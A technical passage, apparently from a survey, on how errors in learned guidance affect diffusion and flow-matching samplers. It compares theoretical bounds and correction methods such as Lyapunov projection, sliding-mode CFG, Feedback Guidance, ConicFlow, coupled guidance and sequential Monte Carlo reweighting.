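In the test case, the gain is at most 0.5 and the drift error has size 0.2, so the deviation over the whole path has size at most 0.10. Its actual size is 0.062. Users care more about the finished sample than about the path. The gain from the size of the drift error to the final state is 0.495 here, which limits the final shift to 0.099.

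Measuring errors by their total size has an advantage over the contraction bound $D/c$ when a disturbance is short but strong, because its total size can be small even if its maximum speed $D$ is large. But this approach also relies on contraction. If the flow drives trajectories apart, the gain over one unit of time is still finite but can be exponentially large.

### A reward bound from the path KL

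Risk-sensitive control relates the size of the disturbance to how much it changes the distribution of trajectories. Qi's equation penalizes the opponent's disturbance $h$ by $\|h\|^2/(2\eta)$. By Girsanov's theorem, these penalties add up to $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence between the disturbed and the undisturbed trajectories. Pradhan and Yüksel describe how, as a result, solving a risk-sensitive problem for a nominal system gives an upper bound on the cost of any system within a given KL divergence of it.

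For a sampler, let $P^*$ be the distribution of exact guided trajectories and $\hat P$ that of the actual ones. Then for every $\theta>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[r] \;\ge\; -\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[e^{-\theta r}\big]-\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P^*).$$

To prove the bound, we reweight the exact trajectories in proportion to $e^{-\theta r}$, which favours low rewards. The KL divergence of $\hat P$ from this new distribution is $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P^*)+\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[r]+\log\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[e^{-\theta r}]$. The bound follows because this divergence cannot be negative. The user can choose the $\theta$ that gives the best guarantee. With that choice, and when the path KL is small, the loss in average reward is at most about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where the variance is taken under exact guidance.

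In the test case, the best choice is $\theta\approx0.48$, which gives a bound of 0.076 on the reward loss, about ten times the actual loss of 0.0075. No proof that uses only the path KL could lower this bound, because another sampler with the same path KL of 0.02 widens the spread from 0.245 to 0.32 and loses exactly 0.076. The constant error does less harm because it shifts the mean near the peak of the reward, where a small shift lowers the reward only slightly.

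The bound holds without assuming contraction and for any number of modes. The earlier robot succeeds 84% of the time under exact guidance. If the path KL is 0.005, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a success rate of at least 79% with the learned value function. The risk-sensitive bound with the best $\theta$ raises this guarantee to 80.2%.

### How the bounds compare

The next table collects the results for the test case.

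| Result | Quantity | Bound | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-uncertainty equation | loss in $J$ | none | 0.010 |
| Continuity theorems | loss in $J$ | none | 0.010 |
| Grönwall's inequality | shift of the finished sample | 0.64 | 0.086 |
| Contraction | shift of the finished sample | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| H-infinity gain | size of the deviation along the path | 0.10 | 0.062 |
| Risk-sensitive bound | loss in average reward | 0.076 | 0.0075 |

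Contraction looks best partly because the flow in this example contracts at the same rate everywhere and the error always points in the same direction. If we knew only that each sample moves by at most 0.086, we could also bound the reward loss by 0.076.

The contraction bound no longer applies if the reward is made constant, so that the correct guidance is zero, while the base drift of $2x$ and the gradient error stay the same. Trajectories then separate at a rate of 2, and the finished samples shift by 0.64, exactly Grönwall's limit. The path KL is still 0.02, and the total variation between the exact and the actual samples is 0.07 in both cases.

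To use any of these results on an image generator, a user needs quantities that are hard to obtain:

| Result | What the user must know | Can it be measured on an image model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-uncertainty equation | the largest gradient error at any state, and the solution of the equation | no |
| Continuity theorems | that a sequence of models converges to the true one | not from a single trained model |
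| Contraction | the slowest contraction rate and the largest drift error at any state | only at sampled states, so the true worst case may be worse |
| H-infinity gain | the gain and the total size of the drift error | the error can be estimated on sampled paths, but the worst-case gain cannot |
| Risk-sensitive bound | the path KL and the rewards under exact guidance | the path KL can be estimated in some cases, but exact guided samples are unavailable |

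The separation rate at a sampled state is the easiest of these to compute. Power iteration, which Abyaneh and colleagues describe for their eigenvalue penalty, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, without storing the matrix, to find the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute size. Three or four repetitions were enough for a stable penalty in their networks. For an image model near $t=1$, however, the eigenvalue it finds is usually a strongly negative one. For the straight-line flow, adding $I/(1-t)$ to the Jacobian fixes this, because the exact base Jacobian then has no negative eigenvalues and power iteration finds the most positive one. Guidance may require a larger shift.

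Exchanging the two samplers in the risk-sensitive bound removes the need for exact guided samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[r] \;\le\; \frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\theta r}\big]+\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,\hat P).$$

This bounds how much reward the user could gain from exact guidance, and the first term needs only samples from the actual sampler. But the KL divergence is now an average over exact trajectories, which are still unavailable.

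The original path KL averages over the sampler's own trajectories, so a user can estimate it when $\lambda$ is small and the schedule is memoryless. The user runs the base model to the end several times from a state that the sampler visits, then applies the covariance identity for the value gradient. This gives a noisy but unbiased estimate $g_1$ of the true gradient of the expected reward, and a separate set of runs gives another, $g_2$. If $\hat g$ is the learned gradient, the average of $(\hat g-g_1)\cdot(\hat g-g_2)$ equals $\|e\|^2$, because the errors in $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent and average to zero. Averaging over many states and times, weighted by $\lambda^2\sigma_t^2/2$, then gives the path KL without requiring an accurate gradient estimate at any single state. The method requires an accurate base model and many sampling runs per state. It is biased for strong guidance, because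 the true gradient then involves the logarithm of an average that a few high-reward samples can dominate.

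## Correcting guidance during sampling

Lookahead gradients, gradient penalties and reward damping are meant to make the guidance more accurate. Other methods use an inaccurate gradient but limit its effect during sampling. They adjust the guidance at each state, restrict the path, or run many samples together and drop the bad ones.

### Forcing an energy to fall

Control engineers often prove that a system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy that keeps falling along every path. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Guidance*, choose an energy $E\ge0$ that is low where the reward is high, such as the highest possible reward minus $r$. They then correct any guidance term $u$ so that this energy falls at a chosen rate $c$:

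$$u^* = u-\frac{\max(0,\,q)}{\|\nabla E\|^2}\,\nabla E,\qquad q=\nabla E\cdot(b_t+u)+c\,E .$$

If the energy already falls fast enough, $q$ is negative and the guidance stays the same. Otherwise the correction removes just enough uphill movement.

In continuous time, the energy at the end is at most $e^{-c}$ times its initial value. Zhang and colleagues recommend a $c$ between 0 and 1. Up to 37% of the energy can remain at $c=1$, and up to 82% at $c=0.2$. The energy reaches zero only in the limit of infinite time, but sampling stops at $t=1$. The correction also grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero while the energy stays positive, for example near a minor peak of the reward.

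The guarantee concerns only the energy in the formula, so if this energy comes from a wrong value function, the projection enforces the error. Suppose the base velocity is $-x$, which keeps a sample at the correct point $x=0$, but the learned energy is $(x-3)^2$, with a false minimum at 3. With $c=1$, the projection moves any sample between 0 and 3 towards 3 at a speed of at least $(3-x)/2$, whatever the original guidance was. A sample that should stay at 0 therefore ends at 1.18 or higher.

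More generally, if $E$ is a constant minus a learned value function with gradient error $e$, the projection guarantees a rise in the true value only where $e\cdot v < cE$, where $v$ is the projected velocity. This condition ignores the value function's change over time. Near a learned peak, $E$ is almost zero, so even a small error can invalidate the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor energy can steer samples to worse regions.

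The projection can distort the distribution even when the energy is right. It lowers the energy of every sample, but the tilted distribution includes samples with middling rewards. In one synthetic test, the samples gathered along the edge of the low-energy region instead of filling the S-shaped target. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to build a projection that also preserves the target distribution.

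The experimental results are mixed. In tests on filling in a masked square in face photographs, the version with the guarantee above lowered FID for only two of eight combinations of model and guidance method, and by no more than 0.11. It raised FID for five, in one case from 18.7 to 24.2. A stricter version, which requires progress in every coordinate, lowered FID for seven of the eight. In offline reinforcement learning, the projection raised the average score over nine tasks for nine of ten combinations, and the best average rose from 71.0 to 76.2.

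A test on eight Gaussian clusters shows how noisy such comparisons can be. The original guidance does not use $c$, yet its Wasserstein distance to the target at a fixed strength ranges from 0.29 to 0.45 across the rows for different values of $c$. The projected method's distance ranges from 0.28 to 0.39.

### Switching the guidance back and forth

Classifier-free guidance multiplies $d$, the difference between the velocities with and without the prompt, by the guidance scale $1+w$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Ctrl*, treat $d$ as an error signal that should decay during sampling. They use sliding-mode control, which pushes a system towards a chosen surface with a fixed force and reverses the force whenever the system crosses the surface. At step $n$ the rule is

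$$s_n=d_n-\tilde d_{n-1}+m\,\tilde d_{n-1},\qquad \tilde d_n=d_n-k\,\mathrm{sign}(s_n),$$

and the sampler follows the velocity without the prompt plus $(1+w)\,\tilde d_n$. The sign function acts on each coordinate separately, $m$ sets the surface and $k$ the force.

The surface $s=0$ should describe a gradual decay of $d$, but the rule does not divide the change in $d$ by the step length. At $m=6$, the value used in the main experiments, the surface is $d_n=-5\,\tilde d_{n-1}$. At this setting, the rule shrinks a coordinate of $d$ by $k$ if the coordinate is steady and larger than $k$. If the coordinate is much smaller than $k$, the corrected value jumps between $d-k$ and $d+k$ from step to step. The method may therefore work largely by weakening the strongest parts of the guidance.

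Wang and colleagues prove that $s$ reaches zero in finite time if $k$ is large enough, but the proof needs a strong assumption, given in the supplement to *CFG-Ctrl*. The Jacobian of $d$, multiplied by the guidance scale, must be close to the guidance scale times the identity matrix. In $D$ dimensions, the relative deviation must stay below $1/\sqrt D$, which is about 0.8% for an image of 16,384 numbers.

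Exact models violate this assumption. By the formula for the base Jacobian, the Jacobian of $d$ is

$$\frac{t}{(1-t)^3}\Big(\mathrm{Cov}[X_1\mid x,\text{prompt}]-\mathrm{Cov}[X_1\mid x]\Big),$$

which is zero at $t=0$. Knowing the prompt cannot increase the posterior variance on average, so the average of this matrix over the possible prompts never has a positive eigenvalue. The theorem therefore can't explain why the method works.

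The image results are better than the theory. The table compares three generators on 5,000 MS-COCO captions. CFG-Zero* is an earlier method that rescales the velocity predicted without the prompt.

| Generator | FID, standard | FID, CFG-Zero* | FID, sliding mode | ImageReward, standard | ImageReward, CFG-Zero* | ImageReward, sliding mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 0.889 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
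| FLUX.1-dev | 27.3 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 0.875 | 1.030 | 1.056 |
| Qwen-Image | 35.4 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 1.106 | 1.194 | 1.204 |

Most of the gain in ImageReward over standard guidance also appears with CFG-Zero*. The method adds less than 1% to sampling time at 1024 by 1024 pixels, but $k$ needs tuning for each generator (0.1 for SD3.5 and Qwen-Image, 0.7 for FLUX.1-dev).

The sliding-mode version has its clearest advantage at high guidance scales. On FLUX.1-dev, standard guidance and the other methods performed best at a scale of 2 and deteriorated quickly above it. The sliding-mode version kept improving beyond 2 and lost only a little at very large scales, as we would expect if it limits how far the guidance can push. But the controller has no information about which direction is right, so it cannot correct an error that both velocity predictions contribute to $d$.

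### Choosing the strength by optimal control

Instead of changing the guidance term itself, Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, let its weight $w$ vary. Let $G_t(x)$ be the log-probability of the requested class given the noisy state, minus its value before sampling. With exact scores and $\sigma_t=\sqrt2$, they show that $G_t$ rises at an average rate of $(1+2w)\|\nabla G_t\|^2$ along the guided path. Increasing $w$ always helps by this measure, so they subtract $\alpha$ times the path KL from the conditional sampler without extra guidance. The objective is then

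$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1(1+2w-\alpha w^2)\,\|\nabla G_t\|^2\,dt$$

plus a constant, if we rescale time to our convention. Looking only at the current moment gives $w=1/\alpha$. To account for the future, let $F_t(x)$ be the best achievable value of the rest of the integral. The optimal weight is

$$w^*_t(x)=\frac1\alpha\left(1+\frac{\nabla G_t\cdot\nabla F_t}{\|\nabla G_t\|^2}\right).$$

Guidance should be stronger where moving towards the class also leads to states from which later guidance works well.

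Azangulov and colleagues also prove that the finished samples stay within the support of the requested class, the region where its data lie, though the samples may cluster in a small part of it. The proof assumes bounded data, a bounded positive $w$, exact scores and continuous time. For a constant $w$, the same argument bounds the KL divergence from the class distribution by $\frac{w^2}{1+2w}\log\frac1{p(y)}$, where $p(y)$ is the share of the class in the data. For a class that makes up one in 1,000 images and $w=6.5$, the bound is about 21, which allows a very large distortion.

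Finding the best weight at every state was practical only for a small Gaussian mixture. For images, unstable gradients of the score network prevented this, so Azangulov and colleagues trained a weight that depends only on time. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, this schedule slightly raised the confidence of a separate classifier but worsened FID compared with a constant $w=1/\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | FID, constant | FID, learned schedule | Classifier confidence, constant | Classifier confidence, learned schedule |
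|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 6.62 | 0.829 | 0.835 |
| 2.5 | 8.26 | 9.13 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

The objective assumes that the network's scores are exact. Azangulov and colleagues warn that the method may compound the errors in inexact scores. A learned weight can shrink a bad gradient but cannot correct its direction, and training here does not measure where the gradient is bad.

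### Adapting the strength to the sample

Feedback Guidance starts from an assumption about how the model is wrong. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, suppose that the learned distribution for a prompt mixes the correct one with a share $1-\pi$ of the distribution without a prompt. Subtracting that share from the density and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the correct score,

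$$s(x)+\Lambda\,\big(s(x,y)-s(x)\big),\qquad \Lambda=\frac{R}{R-(1-\pi)},$$

where $R$ is the learned density of the noisy state with the prompt divided by its density without it. If $\pi=0.85$, a typical state with $R=1$ gets a guidance scale of 1.18, and a state with $R=0.2$ gets 4. As $R$ approaches 0.15, the scale tends to infinity, so the method sets an upper limit.

This formula, unlike standard classifier-free guidance, targets the same distribution at every noise level, because adding noise to a mixture gives the same mixture of the noised components. It is exact if the assumed mixture and the scores are correct. Koulischer and colleagues chose the mixture for its simplicity and consider it unlikely to describe trained models closely.

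The sampler estimates $R$ as it runs. After each noisy step, it compares the new state with the means that the network predicted with and without the prompt. If the state is closer to the mean with the prompt, $R$ rises. But guidance has just moved the state in that direction. If the two means differ by $\Delta m$ and the step noise has variance $v$, then $\log R$ rises on average by

$$(2\Lambda-1)\,\frac{\|\Delta m\|^2}{2v}.$$

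With $\Lambda=1+w$, this is the same factor $1+2w$ that Azangulov and colleagues find for the true log-probability. If the model is exact, the sample does become more likely to match the prompt, but $R$ rises just as much when the model is wrong, because the comparison uses the model's own predictions. Koulischer and colleagues counter this by subtracting a tuned constant from $\log R$ at each step.

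Feedback Guidance adapts to each sample, but on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels it did not beat limited-interval guidance, which guides only within a well-chosen range of intermediate noise levels. With a stochastic sampler, FID (lower is better) was 5.00 for standard guidance, 3.76 for Feedback Guidance and 3.59 for limited-interval guidance. With a deterministic sampler, the scores were 2.97, 2.50 and 2.31.

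The guidance strength did vary with the prompt as intended. In a test with 60 prompts on Stable Diffusion 2, prompts for famous images that the model had probably memorised received the least guidance, and the hardest prompts received the most. The test did not measure whether this produced better images.

### Planning the path under constraints

A sampler can also plan several steps ahead. *ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho et al., 2026) adds a condition, $h(x_1)\le0$, to the control problem of adjoint guidance flow, where $h$ expresses requirements that the finished sample must meet. The objective is still to minimize a penalty on the size of the pushes minus the final reward, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Planning the whole run at every step would take too much computation, so *ConicFlow* uses receding-horizon control, which plans only the next $H$ of $N$ steps, applies the first push and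 plans again from the new state. An error in one step changes the starting point of the next plan, so later pushes can respond to it.

Each plan needs an estimate of the finished sample. One version treats the state at the end of the planning window as if it were finished. The other uses a flow map to predict where the base flow would take that state. To enforce the requirements, the planner adds $\mu\,h$ to the cost and repeatedly updates

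$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu+\eta\,h(\text{predicted sample})\big),$$

so a violated requirement gains weight. The number $\eta$ sets the size of each update.

For the flow-map version with exactly solved plans, the extra cost compared with planning the whole run is at most

$$\frac12\,\kappa^2G^2\lambda\;\frac{N-H}{N}.$$

Here $G$ measures how sensitive the reward and the requirements are to a change in the sample, and $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the base flow can amplify a displacement. The proof assumes that the base velocity is an affine function of the state, the reward is concave, and the requirements are convex and can be strictly satisfied by some plan. Khalafi and colleagues show that using the flow map gives the better of their two bounds if $\kappa\le\sqrt2$. Standard Gaussian data have $\kappa=\sqrt2$, so they just meet this condition. Data with separate modes do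 not have an affine velocity, and their $\kappa$ can be far larger.

The sampler solves each plan only approximately, and these errors can compound too. With $K$ updates of $\mu$ per plan, the bound on the distance from the ideal receding-horizon path is proportional to

$$\frac{1+\bar\kappa+\dots+\bar\kappa^{N-1}}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\bar\kappa$ bounds how strongly the first planned state responds to a change in the starting state. For 28 steps, the sum in the numerator is 134 at $\bar\kappa=1.1$ but only 9.5 at $\bar\kappa=0.9$.

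Khalafi and colleagues edited FLUX.1-dev images by requiring the PickScore for an edit prompt to reach 1.1 to 1.5 times its original value. ConicFlow met the requirement in almost every case. It used as little as a twentieth of the control energy (the total squared size of the pushes) of HardFlow, an earlier constrained method. HardFlow's success rate fell as the threshold rose, and its images eventually showed noise and artifacts.

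Without hard requirements, ConicFlow raised ImageReward by 2.05 on average over a shared range of control energy, compared with 1.28 for both HardFlow and FMRG. This average covers only four pairs of prompt and random seed. An image can meet a PickScore threshold without being good, because PickScore may be wrong. In a two-dimensional test, Khalafi and colleagues placed the peak of the reward away from the data, and ConicFlow reached that peak with the least control energy. Efficient planning therefore does not protect against a reward that draws samples away from realistic data.

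### Keeping noise and data paired

*Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching*, whose error bound appeared earlier, gives a rule for staying closer to the states that the model saw in training. From a noisy state $x$, the velocity predicts both ends of the straight line, the noise $\hat x_0=x-t\,b_t(x)$ and the clean sample $\hat x_1=x+(1-t)\,b_t(x)$. Guidance adds a correction $g$ to the clean sample. In an ordinary Euler step, this implicitly moves the predicted noise by $-\frac{t}{1-t}g$, which can make it very unlike the Gaussian noise used in training. The new method controls the movement with a number $\beta$:

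$$x_{t+\Delta}=(1-t-\Delta)\Big(\hat x_0-\frac{\beta t}{1-t}\,g\Big)+(t+\Delta)\,(\hat x_1+g).$$

Ordinary guidance has $\beta=1$. *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* recommends $\beta=0$, which leaves the predicted noise unchanged, or $\beta=-1$, which moves it in the same direction as the clean sample.

Lowering $\beta$ also makes guidance much stronger. Halfway through a run of 28 steps, one step moves the state by $0.07g$ at $\beta=1$, by $0.54g$ at $\beta=0$ and by $g$ at $\beta=-1$. With $\beta=0$ or $-1$, the push does not shrink in proportion to the step length, so these settings have no continuous-time limit in general. The error bound assumes such a limit, so it does not cover them.

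In a simulated robot task with an added obstacle, the success rate over 256 trials was 21% without guidance, 36% with ordinary guidance, 77% with $\beta=0$ and 81% with $\beta=-1$. Stronger guidance could explain part of this gain, so a second experiment varied the strength of ordinary guidance on four robot-hand tasks in which the controller received only part of the desired movement. Across a wide range of strengths, ordinary guidance deteriorated sharply when it received 20% of the coordinates or fewer. Coupled guidance worked nearly as well with about 5% of the coordinates as with all of them.

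On images, the benefit depended on whether guidance used the base model's Jacobian. The table gives FID on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels for ΠGDM, with and without the Jacobian.

| Task | With Jacobian, ordinary | With Jacobian, coupled | Without Jacobian, ordinary | Without Jacobian, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a masked area | 18.3 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Removing blur | 70.5 | 22.2 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
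| Raising resolution | 49.7 | 8.5 | 46.0 | 50.4 |

This fits the explanation that the Jacobian becomes unreliable when samples drift from the training states. All these tasks use noiseless measurements, and the gains may be smaller with noisy measurements. The rule cannot correct a wrong $g$, because it applies the same $g$ at both ends.

### Running many samples and reweighting them

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the guidance error itself. It runs $M$ samples, called particles, side by side, gives each a weight, and regularly draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Good particles are copied and poor ones disappear. Suppose a particle moves from $x$ to $x'$, where $p$ is the base model's probability density for this step, $\hat p$ is the guided sampler's, and $\hat V_t$ is the learned value function. The weight is

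$$\frac{p(x'\mid x)}{\hat p(x'\mid x)}\;e^{\lambda[\hat V_{t+\Delta}(x')-\hat V_t(x)]}.$$

Each particle starts with weight $e^{\lambda\hat V_0(x_0)}$, and we use the true reward as $\hat V_1$. When we multiply the weights along a path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $e^{\lambda r(x_1)}$ times the ratio of the base path's probability to the guided path's. With unlimited particles, the weighted particles follow the tilted distribution of the base model, however wrong the learned value function was. The weights also remove the initial value function bias. A better value function still helps because it makes the weights more even.

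The method needs a stochastic sampler. Without noise, the ratio of step probabilities is undefined, and copies of a particle stay identical until sampling ends.

### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

Very uneven weights leave only a few useful particles. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions, reweighting needs about

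$$M\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{proposal})}$$

samples, where the proposal is the distribution that produces them. Far fewer are not enough, and somewhat more are enough.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of target to proposal density over samples from the target. If this average is $D$ and the log-ratio does not vary much, typical samples from the target are about $e^D$ times as likely under the target as under the proposal. A sample from the proposal therefore falls in the region of these typical samples with probability about $e^{-D}$, so it takes about $e^D$ samples to get one there.

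When guided paths are the proposal, the relevant divergence is the path KL of the exact sampler from the actual one. If $\|\sigma_t^\top e\|=0.1$ throughout, this KL is $0.005\lambda^2$. The estimated number of samples is then about 7 at $\lambda=20$ and about 270,000 at $\lambda=50$. Halving the gradient error at $\lambda=50$ would lower the estimate to about 23.

Reweighting works well for the earlier mixture with modes at $-5$ and $5$ and a step reward, on which plug-in guidance had no effect. The tilted distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.65 from the base distribution, so a few particles are enough. If the better mode contained one in a million base samples but almost all of the tilted distribution's mass, reweighting would need about a million particles.

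An older criterion uses the squared weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that accuracy is guaranteed when $M$ is much larger than $\rho=1+\chi^2$, where the $\chi^2$ divergence is the variance of the weights after scaling their mean to 1. It also uses $\rho$ to derive a sample size necessary for worst-case accuracy. The effective sample size, a common measure of how many particles still contribute, is about $M/\rho$. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 3 apart, $\rho$ is about 8,100, while $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 90.

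The gap comes from rare, very large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where $\rho$ is infinite but $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is finite. The KL criterion marks where reweighting begins to work, but it does not guarantee high accuracy there. The first term of the associated error bound falls as $M^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

### When early errors fade

Weighting and resampling during the run can avoid one very large correction at the end. If a total KL of 12.5 builds up evenly over 25 steps, each step contributes 0.5. The benefit depends on whether later steps remove the effects of earlier random choices. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this happens.

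The main condition concerns the learned score $s$. Far from the origin, it must point inwards strongly enough, and it must not grow faster than linearly:

$$\langle x,s(x)\rangle\le-\gamma\|x\|^2+C,\qquad \|s(x)\|^2\le L\,(1+\|x\|^2).$$

Two populations of particles with different starting distributions become more alike with every step if the rate $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold set by the noise schedule, the steps are short enough, and the weights meet further conditions. Under these conditions, the inward pull brings distant particles back, and the fresh noise gives particles from different places a chance to reach the same region. Strasman and colleagues measure the difference between the populations with a version of total variation that gives more weight to regions far from the origin.

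This allows early errors to fade even if the deterministic flow doesn't contract everywhere. The guaranteed rate may still be extremely slow for images, because typical distances between states grow with the square root of the dimension, and the Gaussian distributions after one step from two distant states barely overlap.

Strasman and colleagues split the final error into a random part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$ and a bias that adding particles does not remove. The bias comes from the starting distribution, the step length, the learned score and approximate weights. Their general algorithm applies the last weights before the last move, so errors in the value estimates do not cancel completely as they do in the weights above. Later steps can also be wrong even if the effect of an early error fades. For example, a sampler with a wrong but inward-pointing score can lose its dependence on the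 starting point and still produce the wrong distribution.

### Which correction acts on which error

| Error | Corrections that act on it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A plug-in estimate ignores the range of possible finished samples | lookahead gradients, reward damping, reweighting with the true reward | damping is exact only in special cases; reweighting may need too many particles |
| A learned value function has false slopes | gradient penalties, reweighting with the true reward | errors that vary gradually; uneven weights |
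| Guidance is too strong or too weak | optimal-control schedules, Feedback Guidance, sliding-mode control | a wrong direction |
| Guidance takes samples to unfamiliar states | coupled guidance, ConicFlow's penalty on large pushes, score filtering | errors of the base model at the states that samples still reach |
| Samples end in the wrong mode | best-of-$n$, reweighting | modes that no sample reaches |
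| Samples miss a hard requirement | ConicFlow, or the Lyapunov projection if the energy is right | requirements that a faulty network measures |
| Steps are too long | shorter steps | every other error in this table |
| The base model is wrong | score filtering for circulating errors, Feedback Guidance for weak prompts | most other errors of the base model |
| The reward is wrong | pessimistic rewards | errors that all the reward models share |
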